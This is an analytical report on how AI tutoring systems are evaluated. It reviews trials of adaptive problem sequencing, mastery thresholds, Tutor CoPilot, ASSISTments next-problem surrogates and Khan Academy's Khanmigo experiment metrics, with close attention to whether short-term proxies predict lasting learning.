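Two of the Turkish trial's researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, took the second approach in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested it in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same video lectures and tutor. The tutor ran on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and had instructions not to give direct answers. The researchers randomly assigned individual students to two groups. The control group got the practice problems in each module in a fixed order, from easy to hard. In the other group, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each student's next problem.

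The target outcome was a written exam that students took in person with no digital devices. Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.150 SD higher (standard error 0.067), with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.28. The estimate without background controls was 0.156 SD (standard error 0.072). The benefit is probably real, but it could be very small. The researchers analyzed 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled, excluding those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or were not comparable with the rest. They found no significant difference in attrition between the groups.

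The researchers equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, based on typical yearly gains in places such as the United States and Finland. That conversion is hard to interpret for a beginner's Python course, and Angel Chung, the lead author, told The Hechinger Report that it was "not a perfect estimate".

Both groups had the AI tutor, so the trial doesn't test whether the tutor itself helped. The 0.15 SD is the benefit of choosing problems differently for students who already have the tutor.

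### The signals the algorithm used

Students had to solve each problem before moving on, so everyone's eventual success rate was 100%. They also rarely succeeded on the first try, so correct answers were almost useless for telling students apart. The algorithm instead used the number of meaningful attempts each student needed. A language model read the student's successive submissions and counted only those that changed the program's logic, ignoring typo fixes and reformatting. This count explained 14% of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw number of submissions.

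The algorithm assumes that the effort a student needs falls with practice:

new effort = c + (old effort − c) × e^(−τ(1.2 + a))

Here c is the effort the student will still need after mastering the topic, τ is how fast the student learns, and a is the problem's difficulty, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). The expected number of meaningful attempts is 0.9 × new effort × (1 + a).

Suppose a student starts with an effort of 4, c is 1, and the next problem is hard (a = 2). A fast learner (τ = 0.5) would need about 4.3 attempts and a slow one (τ = 0.1) about 8.6. If the student needs four attempts, which is about four and a half times as likely for the fast learner, the algorithm shifts its estimate toward the fast learner. It then simulates the next ten problems and picks the difficulty that best matches the student's estimated skill.

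A second model predicted whether the student would be a fast or slow learner, so that each module didn't have to start from scratch. It used the difficulty of earlier problems, the time the student took to solve them, the number of meaningful attempts and a score for the quality of the student's chats with the tutor. Asking for explanations raised the chat score, and asking for answers lowered it.

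In simulations, the adaptive algorithm earned a reward of 0.94 out of a possible 1, and the fixed sequence earned 0.58. But the researchers had defined that reward themselves, as a match between difficulty and skill, and had assumed that harder problems teach more, so only the exam could show whether the students learned more. The trial also did not isolate the value of the chat and coding signals, because no group had an adaptive sequence based on ordinary data alone, such as time and number of submissions. In the simulations, removing the language-model features lowered the reward only from 0.942 to 0.935.

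### Why the adaptive sequence may have helped

Both groups completed almost the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive sequence spent about three more minutes on each. According to The Hechinger Report, they practiced for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less in the control group. The adaptive group's conversations with the tutor also scored higher for quality, although both groups used the same tutor.

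Chung and colleagues estimate that the extra time accounts for a gain of 0.185 SD, slightly more than the whole effect, leaving −0.030 SD for everything else. They caution that this estimate may not be causal, because nobody randomized how long students worked.

A simpler explanation is that the adaptive group got harder problems. Harder problems take longer, and a fixed sequence of them might have worked just as well. The researchers argue against this using a pilot study that had assigned difficulty at random, in which harder problems did not significantly raise exam scores. But that analysis had only 28 observations, and the estimated gain was 0.417 SD per difficulty level with a standard error of 0.358, so the true effect could be much larger than the one in the main trial.

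Beginners gained 0.215 SD (p = 0.012), while students who already knew some Python gained 0.008 SD (p = 0.941). The fixed sequence may have suited the experienced students well enough. However, a rough calculation from these figures gives p ≈ 0.13 for the difference between the two groups, so it could be due to chance. The students had also volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications, and less motivated students might give up on harder problems.

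## Reaching a mastery threshold: the NUMI trial in Tennessee

A mastery threshold looks harder to cheat than a practice score, because a student who copies one answer from an AI can still fail the next question. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a threshold with nearly 7,000 middle-school students. About half had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among students without an AI tutor, this rule almost doubled the share who reached the threshold but did not raise scores a week later.

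### One class period and a four-question test

The trial took place in the spring of 2026 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, which had also hosted the two-year Khanmigo trial. Students in grades 6 to 8 spent one math class on NUMI, a practice platform that the team developed for the study. They watched a video and answered a set of practice questions (Exercise 1), then watched a second video, answered a harder set on the same topic (Exercise 2) and took a short quiz. At login, the platform made three independent random assignments for each student.

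| | Half of the students | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | One topic for their grade, such as dividing fractions | A second topic, such as percentages |
| Moving on | Only after three correct answers in a row and at least a minute of the video | Whenever they liked, after trying one question |
| Help | Worked solutions and an AI tutor | Worked solutions only |

The AI tutor had instructions never to give the final answer. Before attempting a question, students could ask for a hint, which was a choice between two possible first steps. After a mistake, the tutor led them through the solution and asked a question at each step.

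A week later, 90% of the students took a test in class, and teachers had instructions not to help with the math. The test had four questions, one for each exercise in the grade's two topics, so every student answered two on the topic they had practiced and two on the topic they had not.

### The unpracticed topic as a comparison

The trial had no group without practice, so the topic students didn't practice serves as the comparison. Students with neither the mastery rule nor the AI tutor averaged 0.780 correct answers out of two on the practiced topic and 0.672 on the other. The difference of 0.108 questions, or 5.4 percentage points per question, is an estimate of how much they learned from the session.

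Subtracting a student's score on the unpracticed topic from their score on the practiced one removes anything that affects both equally, such as general ability in math. Because topics are assigned at random, differences in difficulty cancel out on average. Suppose that without practice students would get 50% of percentage questions right and 30% of fraction questions, and that practice adds 5 points to either. Students who practiced percentages will score 25 points higher on their practiced topic than on the other (55% against 30%), and students who practiced fractions will score 15 points lower (35% against 50%). The average of 25 and −15 is 5, the true benefit. If practicing one topic also helps with the other, this method will understate the benefit.

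The subtraction is less useful for comparing students who had the mastery rule with students who didn't, because randomization had already made those groups similar. It also adds noise from two more test questions. The standard error for the rule's effect is 0.034 questions with the subtraction and 0.028 for the practiced questions alone. The trial's analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), still makes the difference between the two topics the single primary outcome. The plan is dated April 9, six days after the test week ended, so it protects less against choosing outcomes to fit the results than a plan written beforehand would.

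### More students reached the threshold, but scores did not rise

These are the effects of the mastery rule among students without the AI tutor.

| | Without the rule | Effect of the rule (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **Exercise 1, during class** | | |
| Questions completed | 5.22 | +4.62 (4.1 to 5.1) |
| Correct answers | 2.24 | +1.23 (1.0 to 1.4) |
| Minutes | 8.99 | +6.69 (5.8 to 7.6) |
| Three correct in a row | 29.6% | +28.7 points (25.6 to 31.8) |
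| **Test a week later, in questions** | | |
| Practiced minus unpracticed, both exercises | 0.108 | −0.010 (−0.077 to 0.057) |
| Practiced minus unpracticed, Exercise 1 | 0.043 | −0.012 (−0.057 to 0.033) |
| Practiced minus unpracticed, Exercise 2 | 0.065 | +0.001 (−0.040 to 0.042) |
| Practiced questions only, out of two | 0.780 | −0.040 (−0.095 to 0.015) |

On the primary outcome, the interval excludes gains above 0.057 questions, which is about 0.06 SD and just over half the benefit of the practice session. On the practiced questions alone, it excludes gains above 0.015 questions, or about 0.02 SD. The rule greatly changed what students did, unlike the helpers in the reading-tutor trials, and the trial was large enough to detect a fairly small benefit.

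Among students who had the rule but no AI tutor, those who reached the threshold in Exercise 1 later got the matching test question right 44.9% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the others. A product team using the threshold as a proxy might have assumed that reaching it caused this 19-point difference, and forecast that bringing another 28.7% of students to it would raise the average score by about 5.5 points. The trial estimated a loss of 1.2 points for Exercise 1, and the upper end of the interval was a gain of 3.3 points. The students who reached the threshold probably did better later largely because they were already better at math.

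The trial is less decisive about whether students learned anything from the additional practice. Students without the rule gained 4.3 points on the matching question from the video and about 9 minutes of work on Exercise 1. At that rate, 6.7 more minutes would have added 3.2 points, which is just inside the interval.

The rule also kept many students from the harder material. Across students with and without the AI tutor, 56% of those under the rule attempted Exercise 2, compared with 78% of the rest. The estimates for both exercises are close to zero, so the combined score does not seem to hide greater learning from Exercise 1 offset by less learning from Exercise 2.

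### How a few more correct answers can make a streak

It may seem odd that 1.23 more correct answers per student could bring so many more students to three in a row. The additional questions also went badly, with about 27% answered correctly, compared with 43% for students without the rule. But these are averages over very different students. In a group of ten, the results could come about like this:

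| Students | Additional questions, in total | Additional correct answers, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 who get three in a row with or without the rule | 0 | 0 |
| 3 who get three in a row only because of the rule | 12 | 9 |
| 4 who never do | 34 | 3 |
| All 10 | 46 | 12 |

Students answer 4.6 more questions on average and get 1.2 more right, and the share who reach the threshold rises from 30% to 60%. Most of the additional work comes from students who keep getting questions wrong until the class ends.

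The order of the answers matters too. Without the rule, the platform asked students after three questions whether they wanted to continue, so a student who got the first wrong and the next two right could move on without a streak. Under the rule, the same student had to stay, but one more correct answer would complete the streak.

More attempts also give students more chances to reach the threshold by luck. A student who has a 43% chance on every question and learns nothing has a 17% chance of getting three in a row right within five questions, roughly the average number without the rule, and a 37% chance within ten, roughly the average with it. This estimate is rough because real students differ in ability and stop once they succeed, but it suggests that much of the 28.7-point rise could have happened without any learning.

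### Why the additional practice may have taught so little

Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest several reasons why reaching the threshold didn't translate into later scores: lucky streaks, repeated exposure to similar questions, forgetting, and students not taking the test seriously. They say the trial cannot separate these explanations, but its results make some more plausible than others.

Low effort on the test is the least convincing explanation. If a quarter of the students had guessed at everything, the estimated effect of the rule would shrink by about a quarter, but so would the estimated benefit of practice, which was still clearly visible. Low effort could explain the difference only if the rule made students less willing to try a week later. Students under the rule also scored slightly lower on the unpracticed topic, by 0.029 questions, but chance could easily explain that (standard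 error 0.026). One useful check in the analysis plan is to repeat the analysis without students who answered nothing or finished in under three minutes.

Forgetting must have played some part, since students who had just answered three questions in a row correctly got the matching question right less than half the time a week later. But they can't have forgotten everything, because the session as a whole had a lasting benefit. Forgetting would explain the null result only if what students learned from the additional questions faded faster than what they learned from the first few. A test at the end of class could have shown whether students under the rule had learned more. The platform gave a quiz then, but only 37% of students under the rule submitted it, compared with 60% of the others, so the two groups' scores are not comparable.

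Repetition is a more plausible explanation. The questions in an exercise were similar, and students saw a worked solution after each mistake, so they could follow the same steps on the next question without understanding them. The test used the same type of question, but a week later and alongside questions on another topic. Even the immediate benefit of the solutions seems to have been limited. After a mistake, students who had the rule but no AI tutor got their next attempt right only 32% of the time. For many of them, the rule probably just led to more failed attempts.

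The researchers caution that their results do not show that mastery learning is ineffective, and they cite a meta-analysis in which mastery programs raised achievement on average. Their caution is reasonable. Mastery learning is meant to ensure that students understand one unit before starting the next, which matters most when later units build on earlier ones, and one class period is too short to show that benefit. About 42% of the students who had the rule but no AI tutor never reached the threshold, so many of them didn't experience mastery learning as its advocates intend it. According to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, Oreopoulos also does not think the results show that mastery learning is the best way to use AI in math, because the trial compared only four versions of the software.

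A stricter threshold would be a better measure but would take longer. If students needed five correct answers in a row, the student with a 43% chance on each question would have only a 6% chance of passing within ten questions, instead of 37%. But a student who gets 90% of questions right would need about seven questions on average to pass, instead of about four. The researchers worry that the extra time would leave even less for later material. They suggest varying the questions, asking students for brief explanations, or checking again after a delay before declaring a skill mastered. ASSISTments has an optional delayed check, a test given a week after a skill builder.

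### The AI tutor under the mastery rule

The researchers expected the AI tutor to help more under the rule, because students who had to get the next questions right would have a reason to understand their mistakes. The tutor also appeared automatically after mistakes, whereas Khanmigo largely depended on students to start a conversation. Students with both the tutor and the rule went through an average of 2.3 of the tutor's walkthroughs, and 42% typed at least one substantive message about math.

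After a mistake in Exercise 1, students with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get their next attempt right than students under the same rule without the tutor (95% confidence interval 6 to 11). They needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer but took 2.88 minutes longer, which is a substantial amount of time in a 50-minute class.

These comparisons include only mistakes, and the tutor also affected who made them. On the first question, students with the tutor were 8.8 points less likely to make a mistake. This selection problem could make a walkthrough that has no effect look harmful or helpful. Suppose that 60 of 100 students get a question wrong without AI, and 20 of those 60 would get the next one right. The tutor's hints then prevent ten of the mistakes, and its walkthroughs do nothing. If the ten students who avoid a mistake would have got the next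 question right, the success rate after a mistake falls from 33% to 20%. If they would have got it wrong, the rate rises to 40%.

Students who make many mistakes also count many times. When the researchers used only each student's first mistake, the tutor's advantage on the next attempt was 6.9 points. But in the same analysis, students with the tutor were 5.3 points less likely to reach the threshold after that mistake, probably because they had less time. A team would therefore have judged the tutor a success or a failure depending on which of these outcomes it measured.

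The researchers tried to account for the hints. After a wrong answer to the first question, the tutor's advantage on the second was 4.3 points, and the hints could explain most of it. After a wrong answer to the second, the advantage on the third was 9.4 points. This advantage fell to 5.9 points when the researchers assumed that every student who had avoided a mistake because of a hint would have got the next question wrong.

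That assumption is harsh, but the adjustment covers only mistakes that hints prevented, and an earlier walkthrough may also have prevented some. By a rough calculation, the advantage would be only about 2 points if every student who avoided a mistake on the second question because of the tutor would have failed the third. The walkthroughs probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

The delayed test avoids this problem because it includes students whether or not they made mistakes. Under the rule, students with the tutor got the practiced Exercise 1 question right 40.2% of the time, compared with 37.0% for students without the tutor (p = 0.065). The two groups did almost equally well on the matching unpracticed question. The difference on the practiced question is suggestive, but it is the most favorable of several outcomes. On the trial's primary outcome, the difference was 0.026 questions,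 with an interval from −0.04 to 0.09.

The choice of comparison group also matters. These are the average scores on the practiced topic, out of two:

| | No AI tutor | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| No mastery rule | 0.780 | 0.739 |
| Mastery rule | 0.740 | 0.784 |

Students with both the tutor and the rule did no better than students with neither. Among students who had the rule, the tutor looks helpful partly because those with the rule alone scored relatively low. FutureEd reports that students with both scored about 3 points higher than students with conventional software, but that comparison includes only students whose conventional software had the same rule. The apparent synergy between the tutor and the rule is statistically significant on this measure (0.085 questions, standard error 0.039) but not on the primary outcome (0.040, standard error 0.048).

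The researchers also report that the tutor helped more on harder topics (a difference of 5.9 points) than on easier ones (−0.2). But students without the tutor got more of the delayed questions right on the supposedly harder topics (44%) than on the easier ones (30%), so the result is hard to attribute to topic difficulty.

Students with the tutor were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to reach the mastery threshold of three correct answers in a row, a difference that could easily be chance. If the tutor did produce a lasting gain, the threshold would not have shown it. A threshold can therefore be a poor guide to lasting gains even when every student faces the same rule.

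### Tutor CoPilot: a gain in topic mastery

Tutor CoPilot gives human tutors AI suggestions for responding to students' mistakes. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) report a trial of the tool with 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6, who met in online math sessions over about seven weeks. The researchers randomly chose which tutors had the tool.

The trial's main outcome was the exit ticket, a short quiz at the end of a session that students had to pass before starting the next lesson. Tutors couldn't help with it, so it was a better test of what students could do alone than a streak of correct answers during practice with worked solutions. But students took it right after the tutoring, so it did not test whether they would remember the material later.

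Students passed the exit ticket in 62% of sessions without the tool and 66% with it, a gain of 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 7). About a third of this gain came from more students attempting the exit ticket, although the increase in attempts was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In sessions where students attempted it, the pass rate rose by 3.1 points. Tutors with the tool also asked students to explain their reasoning more often and gave less generic praise, so a real improvement in teaching is plausible.

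Wang and colleagues originally planned to use end-of-year MAP math scores as the main outcome. They switched because students often changed tutors, so most had little exposure to the tool and few had much more than others. They still report the MAP analysis, which estimates that having the tool in all of a student's sessions instead of none would change the score by −0.004 SD (interval about −0.10 to 0.09).

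That result provides almost no evidence about whether exit tickets are a good proxy. The students had about four sessions each during the trial. At 0.04 more exit tickets passed per session, four sessions with the tool would add 0.16 exit tickets passed. In earlier data from the same district, each additional exit ticket passed was associated with a MAP score 0.02 SD higher, so the expected gain would be about 0.003 SD. The trial could not have reliably detected an effect thirty times that size.

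The researchers use the same reasoning to forecast a gain of 0.024 SD over a full year of 30 sessions, and they estimate that confirming it would take about 16,000 students. Much like the failed forecast from NUMI's threshold, this one depends on the association between exit tickets and MAP scores across students. It adjusts for students' starting scores, but students can also pass more exit tickets by attending more sessions. Some of the 0.02 SD may therefore come from extra hours of tutoring, which Tutor CoPilot does not provide.

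A more practical check would be to ask students one question on the same topic a week after each session. With about 2,000 sessions in each group, the trial would have had a good chance of detecting a 4-point gain that lasted, but not one that had faded to 2 points.

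## Getting the next problem right: validation across ASSISTments experiments

Of the quick measures used in tutoring, next-problem correctness has the most direct supporting evidence. Prihar and colleagues collected many randomized comparisons from ASSISTments and checked whether the changes that helped students get the next problem right also raised their post-test scores. A single tutoring trial cannot establish this trial-level association. Researchers had already used next-problem measures to compare hints on the platform, but had chosen them on theoretical grounds.

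### How the study worked

In 2022, ASSISTments released data from 88 randomized experiments. Prihar and colleagues used the experiments that had a post-test and gave each student only one intervention, several times during an assignment. This gave them 31 assignments, 51 comparisons between two conditions, and 26,060 records of a student's work on one problem, each matched to a post-test score. One experiment compared multiple-choice problems with open-response ones.

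The researchers looked only at the problem that came right after a student's first exposure to the intervention. From the clicks on that problem, they built five simple measures: whether the student answered correctly on the first try without help, whether the student asked for help, whether the student made no attempt, the number of attempts, and the time before the first answer or request for help.

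The validation used three criteria for a surrogate from earlier statistical work. Across experiments, larger effects on the surrogate should go with larger effects on the post-test. A change that doesn't affect the surrogate shouldn't affect the post-test. And the effect on the surrogate should predict the effect on the post-test. The first and third criteria were judged by the correlation between the two sets of effects. The second was judged by fitting a line through the pairs of effects and checking whether it passed close to the origin.

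They also tried four more elaborate measures. Two were linear regressions that combined the simple measures, and two were neural networks that took as input the student's whole sequence of up to 12 actions and the time between them. The researchers trained one regression and one network to predict students' post-test scores, and the other two models to predict the difference in scores between conditions. They tested each model on one assignment after training it on the other 30. They held out whole assignments rather than single comparisons because comparisons within an assignment often shared a control group.

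### The simplest measure did best

| Measure on the next problem | Correlation between its effects and post-test effects |
|---|---|
| Right on the first try, without help | 0.62 |
| Asked for help | −0.59 |
| Number of attempts | −0.16 |
| Time to first response | 0.04 |
| Made no attempt | −0.01 |
| Regression trained on scores | 0.62 |
| Neural network trained on scores | 0.60 |
| Regression trained on effects | 0.50 |
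| Neural network trained on effects | 0.49 |

Among the simple measures, only the first two had a statistically significant correlation. The regression trained on scores matched next-problem correctness because it worked best using only that measure.

The ranking at the top is less certain than it looks in the table. With 51 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval around 0.62 runs from about 0.42 to 0.77, and it should be somewhat wider because of the shared control groups. Next-problem correctness may not be better than help requests or the first neural network. But it is simpler, and there is no evidence that the neural network's extra complexity helped.

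All the measures passed the intercept test, including those that were useless as surrogates. If a measure's effects are unrelated to post-test effects, the intercept is the average post-test effect, so passing shows only that this average was close to zero. The test also can't rule out individual changes that alter the post-test score without affecting performance on the next problem.

### Predicting scores and predicting effects

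A measure can predict students' scores well and still be a poor guide to how a change in the tutoring affects those scores, as with practice minutes and attendance. For example, strong students may answer the next problem faster, but a good hint could teach everyone more without changing their speed. A short hint could also help students answer faster even if they learn nothing from it.

A model trained on scores can rely on signs of which students are strong. Those signs are similar in both conditions, so the model may predict too small a difference between the conditions. Prihar and colleagues worried about this problem, so they trained two of the models on effects.

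In their data, though, the models trained on effects did worse, probably because each comparison provides only one effect to learn from. The regression therefore had about 50 data points instead of 26,060. It used help requests and the number of attempts, and its correlation of 0.50 was weaker than that of help requests alone, which needed no training. Margueritte and colleagues' method also targets effects, but it has more to learn from because it uses how effects differ between kinds of people within a trial.

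### How much a correlation of 0.62 supports

A correlation of 0.62 means that effects on next-problem correctness account for about 38% of the variation in post-test effects. If both sets of effects are roughly normal and centered on zero, they will have the same sign about 71% of the time, so a team that kept every change with a positive next-problem effect would be wrong about 29% of the time. Large effects are more reliable. When the next-problem effect is two standard deviations above zero, the post-test effect should be positive about 94% of the time.

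These figures describe estimated effects, which are noisy. With roughly 300 students in a group, chance can easily produce a difference of 8 percentage points in the share who get one problem right, which is probably more than most hints achieve. Some of that noise weakens the correlation. But some could inflate it, because both estimates come from the same students. A group that happens to contain stronger students will do better on both measures even if the hint does nothing.

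The post-test is a more serious limitation because it came at the end of the same assignment, a few problems after the intervention. Prihar and colleagues point out that it probably measured performance more than learning, which requires students to retain what they practiced and apply it elsewhere. All the assignments were skill builders, which students generally finish by getting three answers in a row right. Students who needed twelve problems and students who needed four would then take the post-test at a similar level, which hides much of the difference between a good hint and a bad one. The study therefore links performance on the next problem to a test on the same day, but doesn't show whether either predicts what students can do a week later.

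The researchers also left out students who didn't finish the post-test. A hint that made struggling students give up would look effective, because the students left to take the test would be stronger. To guard against this, they used only experiments with no significant difference in completion, which excluded just one. This reduces the risk, but different kinds of students can still drop out at similar rates in each condition. The result also doesn't cover changes that make more students quit.

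The experiments also did not test conversational AI. They compared things like support messages and problem formats. The format can distort the measure, since a student who knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. With a conversational tutor, students may also get the next problem right by copying a procedure the tutor has just explained.

Khan Academy uses a similar measure to judge its AI tutor, but treats help requests differently. ASSISTments counts a student who asks for help on the next problem as not getting it right, while Khan Academy, according to Udeshi and colleagues, leaves such attempts out. Suppose 100 students use each of two versions of a tutor. With the old version, 80 try the next problem alone and 48 of them get it right. With the new one, 60 try it alone and 42 get it right. Khan Academy's measure rises from 60% to 70%, while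 the ASSISTments measure falls from 48% to 42%. Help requests were almost as informative as correct answers in the ASSISTments experiments, so leaving them out discards useful evidence, and the correlation of 0.62 can't be assumed to hold for Khan Academy's measure.

### Retrying a question and answering a new one

Evidence from another platform suggests that getting the next problem right is a good measure only if that problem tests the same skill. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) studied science courses run by the nonprofit CK-12. When a student answered a question wrong, the system randomly chose whether to give no help or some form of help, such as a hint or a paragraph from the lesson, and the student tried again.

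Success on the second try was almost unrelated to success on the next question, with an average correlation of 0.04 across 1,336 biology questions. Second-try success had a correlation of 0.27 with an estimate of the student's ability based on first answers throughout the session. Next-question correctness had a correlation of 0.36 with that estimate, partly because the estimate includes the next question. The researchers conclude that they have to look beyond a single question in their courses because the questions differ so much. In a skill builder, by contrast, the next problem is on the same skill.

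Help can assist with a retry without teaching much, as one biology question shows. Students who saw a paragraph stating that integral monotopic proteins attach to the membrane from one side got the retry right 77% of the time, compared with 69% for students who saw a hint that "mono-" means single. The hint group had slightly higher ability estimates at the end of the session, but that difference could easily be chance.

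For 178 questions where the choice of help clearly affected session ability, Schmucker and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the system chose the help with the best record on each measure.

| How the system chooses help | Right on the retry | Session ability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| By success on the retry | 67.2% | 0.250 |
| By session ability | 60.6% | 0.332 |

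Choosing by the retry captured a little over half of the possible gain in session ability. For most questions, though, it still raised session ability more than choosing by session ability itself. Across the six courses, the researchers could detect differences between forms of help on the retry for 70.5% of questions, but on session ability for only 11%. When they chose by session ability with too little data, they mostly picked up noise. A proxy that is less closely related to learning can therefore lead to better decisions if it is much more precise, at least when the proxy and learning tend to move together. The study had no delayed or outside test, so it is unknown whether they do beyond the session.

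### Forecasting two years ahead

Other research has tried to forecast much later results. *Three Extensions to Evaluating Educational Interventions* (Alvarez-Vargas, 2023) used a trial of number tutoring for first graders at risk of math difficulties. The analysis covered 501 children, some of whom had three half-hour sessions a week for 16 weeks. The tutoring raised scores by an average of about 0.34 SD at the end of the program, but by 0.052 SD two years later.

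Each forecast was the early effect multiplied by the association between early and later scores in the control group. For example, one version of the program raised scores on a test of addition-fact recall by 0.39 SD. In the control group, children who scored 1 SD higher on that test in first grade scored 0.22 SD higher in third grade, after adjustment for background and earlier scores. The forecast was therefore 0.39 × 0.22, or about 0.09 SD.

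| Method | Average forecast (actual effect: 0.052 SD) |
|---|---|
| One early test at a time, no adjustment | 0.123 SD |
| One early test at a time, adjusted for background and earlier scores | 0.056 SD |
| Separate forecasts from all eight early tests, added together | 0.444 SD |
| All eight early tests in one regression | 0.138 SD |

Simple correlations predicted more than twice the real effect. Adding up the separate forecasts overestimated it by far more, because the tests overlap and the sum counts the same improvement in arithmetic several times.

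The adjusted forecast looks almost perfect partly because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Of the 80 individual forecasts, 62 came within 0.20 SD of the actual effect, which is a loose standard when the average effect was 0.05 SD. Forecasting zero every time would have been off by only 0.05 SD on average.

Tests close to what the tutors had taught tended to give higher forecasts than broad achievement tests. A child who has memorized that 3 × 2 = 6 can get that question right without understanding multiplication as well as other children with the same score. Broad tests can err in the other direction because they contain many questions the program didn't prepare children for. The best combination averaged the forecasts from the close test with the smallest effect and the broad test with the largest effect, and came within 0.10 SD of the actual effect.

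This rule came from an exploratory analysis. In a second trial, of a preschool math program, it forecast an effect of 0.21 SD, but the actual effect was 0.04 SD. Alvarez-Vargas thinks the adjustment was probably less complete because that trial had only five baseline measures of children's skills, compared with 14 in the tutoring trial. A tutoring company could reasonably borrow the idea of using both kinds of test, but not the exact rule.

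In the first trial, forecasts tended to be too high for one version of the program and too low for the other, which is more worrying for anyone comparing two versions of a tutor. The versions differed only in the last five minutes of each session, when children practiced either against the clock or with untimed games. The timed version accounted for 29 of the 37 forecasts that were too high, and the untimed version for 32 of the 42 that were too low. All the forecasts for a version rely on the same few later results, so chance could explain some of this. But if timed practice does inflate early scores, a team comparing the two versions on those scores could choose the wrong one.

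### The missing validation for AI tutors

Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison across many experiments with AI tutors. Udeshi and colleagues do not report checking next-item correctness against later tests, and Weatherholtz and colleagues leave mixed-skill practice and more distant assessments to future work. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) measures whether programming students revise their code in line with an AI tutor's feedback, and it also states that its measures still need to be related to post-tests.

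*Predicting Long-Term Student Outcomes from Short-Term EdTech Log Data* (2024) uses students' early activity on learning platforms to predict their later scores outside those platforms. These predictions could help a teacher spot students who need attention, but they don't show whether a change to a tutor that improves the early data would also improve the later scores.

In one trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* compared written hints, human tutors and LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching. Experts supervised LearnLM's messages. Students tutored by LearnLM and by humans did about equally well on immediate measures, such as correcting a mistake, but LearnLM's students did clearly better on the first question of the next unit. The immediate measures alone would not have shown that difference, although a single question on a new topic is still very different from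 a delayed test.

The NUMI trial included a delayed test, so it measured its AI tutor's effect on both the next attempt after a mistake and the matching question a week later. That gives a validation only one pair of effects, which is far too few, since even 51 pairs left Prihar and colleagues with a wide range of plausible correlations.

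## How Khan Academy decides which changes to its AI tutor to keep

Khan Academy changes Khanmigo too often to wait for that kind of validation. Udeshi and colleagues report more than 40 experiments in five months, and Khan Academy describes much of the same work for a general audience in *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor* (2026). Both accounts show how a developer decides which changes to keep when its quick measures disagree and the target outcome is months away.

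### The metrics and the launch rule

The team assumes that a better tutor gets students to think harder during a conversation, that thinking harder builds skills, and that those skills carry over to standardized tests. It tests the first step directly by randomly assigning conversations to different versions of the tutor. The evidence for the later steps is mostly observational, including Eames and colleagues' study of practice time. The independent trial by Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy and Khanmigo only together.

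Udeshi and colleagues sort their metrics by how much weight each has in a decision.

| Type | Metrics | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Next-item correctness in practice exercises; cognitive engagement in Tutor Me, where students bring their own problems | The team tries to raise these, and needs a justification to trade them for secondary metrics |
| Secondary | Waiting time, math errors, giving away the answer before the student's attempt, number of turns, reading level | These may get a little worse if a primary metric improves |
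| Guardrail | Server errors; number of conversations in which a student takes part | These reveal a broken experiment or faulty randomization |

A guardrail metric is one that a change must not worsen, even if it improves the main metric. Khan Academy uses the term more broadly in its post. It counts giving away answers, math errors and the number of turns as guardrails, and says that waiting time, next-item correctness and cognitive engagement can each be a goal in one test and a guardrail in another.

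Developers first try a change on stored examples, such as 63 conversations in which Khanmigo had given away an answer. These tests cover only the tutor's next reply and can't show how a student would respond. If the replies look acceptable, the team runs a live experiment for one or two weeks. According to the post, it launches the change if the "chance to win" is above 95% and no guardrail metric gets worse.

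GrowthBook, the experimentation platform that Khan Academy uses, calculates this number. With the default settings in GrowthBook's *Statistical Details*, the formula amounts to

chance to win = Φ(estimated effect / standard error)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The default also assumes nothing about how large effects usually are. A change that does nothing therefore has about a 5% chance of passing on any one metric.

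"Chance to win" is the probability that a change improved the metric itself. A change could have a 97% chance to win on next-item correctness but a much lower chance of helping students remember more a week later.

### Four experiments

GrowthBook reports relative changes by default, so a 3% gain on a 70% success rate would bring it to 72.1%. The figures below appear to be relative changes too. The margins are for 95% confidence intervals, and a dash means the paper lists no significant change.

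| Change | Answer given away | Next-item correctness | Cognitive engagement | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter guidance from the math agent | −85.5% ± 5.6 | – | −18.1% ± 7.5 | +7.7% ± 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o as the main model | −96.7% ± 4.7 | – | – | +9.9% ± 2.1 |
| Information about prerequisite skills | – | +2.74% ± 2.46 | – | – |
| Summary of the student's recent attempts | – | +3.37% ± 3.79 | – | +2.49% ± 2.69 |

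The math agent is a separate AI step that checks the math before Khanmigo replies. It also used to send Khanmigo guidance, which the team thought made Khanmigo follow its main instructions less closely. After the team limited the agent to checking the student's steps, Khanmigo gave away far fewer answers and replied sooner, but cognitive engagement fell by 18%.

Udeshi and colleagues judged that the new version was working more as intended, and their post lists it among the improvements. They attribute the fall in engagement to students who kept asking for the answer when they no longer got it. This is plausible, because the metric counts such requests as passive. But less guidance could also have made Khanmigo worse at drawing out students' reasoning, and the team based its explanation on observation, not a further experiment. The post reports that answer-giving fell by 50%. It also says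 the quality guardrails "held steady" across the tests of the math agent's speed, which is hard to reconcile with an 18% fall in one of the three core metrics.

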